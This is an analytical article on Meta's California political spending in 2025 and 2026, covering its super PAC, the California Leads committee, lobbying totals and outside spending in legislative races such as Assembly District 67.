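In 2025 Meta gave political committees about 200 times as much as it gave candidates. It contributed more than $25 million to 44 California committees over the year, according to Piedmont Exedra. The 20 legislators who received money in August got at most $118,000 in total, and Jacqui Irwin and Lisa Calderon received $8,900 between them in June. Together, these contributions to legislators equal about 0.5% of what Meta gave to committees.

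The gap was far smaller in June 2023, when Meta gave parties and other political committees less than twice as much as it gave politicians.

In 2025, Meta gave $20 million to its own super PAC, $5 million to a committee called California Leads and $150,000 to the California Democratic Party. These three payments add up to $25.15 million, nearly all of the 2025 total, so the other 41 committees probably received little by comparison. The published analysis doesn't name those 41, and some may be the legislators' own campaign committees.

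| Route in 2025 | Amount | Multiple of the $118,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to 20 legislators in August | At most $118,000 | 1 |
| California Democratic Party | $150,000 | 1.3 |
| Behested payments | $1,245,000 | 11 |
| Lobbying | At least $4.6 million | 39 |
| California Leads | $5 million | 42 |
| Meta's own super PAC | $20 million | 169 |

These amounts add up to about $31.1 million, but Piedmont Exedra reports that Meta spent "nearly $30 million" on California politics. The lower figure most likely leaves out the behested payments, since the other five rows total $29.9 million. Meta's revenue that year was $201 billion, so it earned either amount in less than an hour and a half.

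The behested payments averaged about $36,600 and went to nonprofits that Newsom and legislators of both parties chose. Izzy Gardon, a spokesperson for Newsom, told CalMatters that such payments don't influence the governor or any state decision. Google reported only one in 2025, a $10,000 payment that Senator Wiener requested.

Meta's lobbying spending was by far its highest since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025, down from $10 million the year before, when it was fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic spent much less, a little over $155,000 and $200,000 respectively.

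### Who runs the committees, and why no limit applies

Meta's super PAC is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, and Greg Maurer, another Meta executive, lead it, according to CDO Magazine. Meta moved the $20 million into it in July 2025, about a month before announcing it. In effect, the company transferred money to itself, and the money doesn't help or hurt any politician until the committee spends it.

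A Meta spokesperson told Fox Business that the committee would back candidates of any party who "embrace policies that will keep the state at the forefront" of technology. The committee's platform also includes letting parents decide on their children's online safety. Reuters described the aim as electing people who favour lighter regulation, and reported that Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars.

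By early 2026 Meta had put $65 million into this committee and a second super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*. If Meta had added nothing to its original $20 million for the California committee, the second one received $45 million.

Meta and Google each gave $5 million to California Leads in 2025. The only other donor that year was SV Angel, a venture capital firm. The committee ended the year with more than $9.5 million in cash, so it had spent little of what it raised. The available records don't show who runs it or how it describes its purpose, but its spending in 2026 favoured moderate Democrats over more left-wing ones.

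No limit applies to either committee as long as it spends independently of candidates' campaigns. The US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent spending in Buckley v. Valeo in 1976, reasoning that spending is less likely to be part of a corrupt deal if the candidate isn't involved. The Court extended this protection to corporations in Citizens United in 2010, and lower courts have since applied the same reasoning to contributions to groups that only spend independently. Meta's executives can therefore use a $20 million fund to pay for television ads supporting a candidate, but they can't plan the ads with the candidate.

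The Democratic Party is different because parties do give money to candidates and work closely with them. California limits how much a donor may give a party for that purpose, but not for the party's other work, such as registering voters.

### The 2026 elections

Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that outside groups had spent more than $128 million on Assembly and Senate races by 29 October 2026, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. They also found that technology interests had supplied at least 20% of the contributions to such groups. Half of the ten biggest spenders had received some technology money.

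The spending went mainly to districts where a Democrat and a Republican were in a close race, and to safe Democratic seats where two Democrats with different politics faced each other, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). Two Democrats can face each other in a general election because California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and advances the top two, whatever their party.

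Two new committees spent the most on moderate Democrats. Grow California spent $24 million and California Leads spent $17 million, according to Wolffe's (2026) post-election article, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*. Together they made up 30% of all independent expenditures on legislative races. Grow California's money came mainly from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and Tim Draper, a venture capitalist, so it shouldn't be attributed to Meta.

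Meta didn't give all of the $17 million either. California Leads began the year with about $9.5 million and must have raised roughly $7.5 million more, but the available reports don't break down the new money by donor. If Meta and Google kept giving equal amounts, Meta's share of the $17 million was about $8.5 million. It could be as low as $5 million if only Google gave again, or as high as $12.5 million if only Meta did.

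At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats, and almost all the candidates the technology committees favoured succeeded. One was Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city council member. A Meta-funded committee supported her, according to a photo caption in the Fresno Business Journal's reprint of Wolffe's article, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026).

The committees' high success rate doesn't mean their money decided the races. Political analysts told KQED for *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. A Democrat would have won those seats anyway, so the money could only affect which Democrat won. The committees may also have picked candidates who were already likely to win.

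### Assembly District 67

The best-documented contest is the June primary in District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. The seat was open because Sharon Quirk-Silva had reached her term limit. Ada Briceño, a co-president of the hotel workers' union Unite Here Local 11, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her campaign's polling put her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a moderate Democrat from Cerritos.

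Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million promoting Pulido and attacking Briceño, according to Wolffe. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Hews (2026) broke down the spending by committee in Los Cerritos Community News a few days before the vote.

| Committee or sponsor | Main source of money | Spent by 29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Chris Larsen and Tim Draper | More than $3.2 million |
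| California Leads | Meta and Google | About $1.26 million |
| Citizens for an Affordable California | Airbnb | Nearly $1 million |
| Hotel industry committees | California Hotel and Lodging Association | Nearly $900,000 |
| Advance California | Apartment owners and life sciences companies | More than $700,000 |
| JOBSPAC | California Chamber of Commerce | More than $325,000 |
| Innovation PAC | Uber | More than $264,000 |

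California Leads supplied about 14% of the $9.2 million. If Meta provided half of that, consistent with the equal contributions of 2025, it paid about $630,000, or 7% of the total. Meta's own super PAC doesn't appear in the breakdown.

California Leads also spent early, and only to support Pulido. Voice of OC (2026) reported that it had spent more than $1.2 million on him by early May. It added little afterwards, while Grow California doubled its spending over the same weeks, from $1.6 million to $3.2 million. The attacks on Briceño came from Grow California, landlords, hotels, Uber and other business groups.

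Briceño had much less help. Two local casinos spent a little over $500,000 to support her, and her union spent more than $200,000. Together, that is about 8% of the outside money that Hews counted. In the CalMatters commentary *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026), Crystal Zermeño, a coordinator for California Common Good, put Pulido's share at about 98%. That looks a few points too high, but she is right that the contest was lopsided. She also notes that outside spending totaled about $10 million, more than triple what groups had spent when the seat was last open.

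Briceño blames the money for her defeat, telling Wolffe that Pulido got past the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". She may be right, since she appeared to be the favourite before the advertising began, but the only evidence of her lead is a poll from her own campaign. Without Meta's $630,000, Pulido's side would still have had more than $8 million, so Meta's money alone very likely didn't decide the result. But it was slightly more than his own campaign spent, and more than 50 times what Meta could have given him directly over a full election cycle.

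Pulido won the seat in November against Paulo Morales, a Republican whose campaign had spent only about $25,000 by early May.

### What Meta's own super PAC spent

Much less is known about the $20 million committee, Meta's super PAC. Its largest payment in the available records was $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing, according to the FPPC's list of top contributors as of 18 November (FPPC, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same campaign $500,000 each.

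That is 3% of the $20 million. The FPPC's list covers only contributions to committees that formed around one measure or candidate and raised at least $1 million, so it would miss any advertisements Meta's super PAC bought itself. Wolffe's totals give a rough idea of how much it could miss. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races, including $41 million from Grow California and California Leads. Unless the true total was well above $50 million, that leaves about $9 million for Airbnb, Uber, Meta's super PAC and everyone else. Meta may have spent heavily on other offices, or it may have kept much of the money for later elections.

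The committee's final statement for 2026 isn't due until around the end of January 2027. Cal-Access should already have its independent expenditures from the last 90 days of the campaign, because the committee must also report those within 24 hours.

The FPPC's list also shows less direct routes from Meta to committees supporting candidates. California Leads gave $100,000 to a committee supporting David Penaloza for Assembly in District 68. The California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee gave $75,000 to the same committee and $100,000 to one supporting Sara Deen in District 66. Meta is one of the medical committee's top two donors, although the list doesn't include the amount it gave. A voter who saw an advertisement for Deen from "South Bay Teachers and Health Care Providers" would have to look up the committee's donors, and then those donors' donors, to find Meta.

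None of the known beneficiaries had voted on either AI bill. Pulido, Perea, Penaloza and Deen were not in the Legislature in 2024 or 2025, and neither was Briceño, so the committee spending can't have rewarded or punished any of the five for a vote on SB 1047 or SB 53. It could affect future bills by changing who votes on them.

Five names are a small sample, though. California Leads is known to have spent $1.36 million on Pulido and Penaloza, which is only 8% of its $17 million, so the rest may have helped or hurt sitting legislators. Jeff Gonzalez, a Republican who was in the Assembly when it voted on SB 53, is the only incumbent a technology committee is known to have opposed. That committee was Grow California, not California Leads, and it spent more than $800,000 on one of his Democratic challengers, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California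 Politics*.

### Could the fund work without being spent?

Some critics think a large fund influences even legislators who never receive any of it. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that the money has "a chilling effect". She argued that legislators see the fund and worry it could be used against them in a future election. A member could then soften a bill or quietly drop it, even if Meta had not paid for any advertising.

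If Bracy is right, comparing legislators who received Meta's money with those who didn't would miss the effect, because both groups have the same reason to be afraid. A better test would compare legislators who plan to run again with those who are leaving politics, before and after Meta announced its super PAC.

The Assembly's vote on SB 53 is weak evidence against a strong version of the argument. The bill passed easily less than three weeks after the announcement, but Meta hadn't publicly opposed it, so members had little reason to expect punishment for supporting it.

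The 2026 results could strengthen or ease such fears. A legislator looking at District 67 might conclude that outside money can defeat a front-runner. In District 12, north of San Francisco, Jackie Elward won with union support even though Grow California spent nearly $4 million to help her Democratic opponent, according to KQED. She made the billionaires' money an issue in her campaign. Meta's money wasn't involved, but the race suggests that a candidate can win despite this kind of spending and even use it to her advantage.

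Meta says it wants to elect candidates who support the technology industry, and others in the industry argue that they are only advocating for themselves like any other interest group. The amounts partly support that comparison. AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025, about the same as oil and gas companies. Unions also have large funds. The California Teachers Association put $60.5 million into a single ballot measure in 2026. Jim Ross, the campaign consultant, said that $39 million is "not a huge amount of money" in statewide politics.

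The comparison is weaker for a single legislative seat, where a few million dollars can be many times what the candidates raise themselves. It also doesn't refute Bracy's point, since legislators could be just as afraid of a union's or an oil company's fund.
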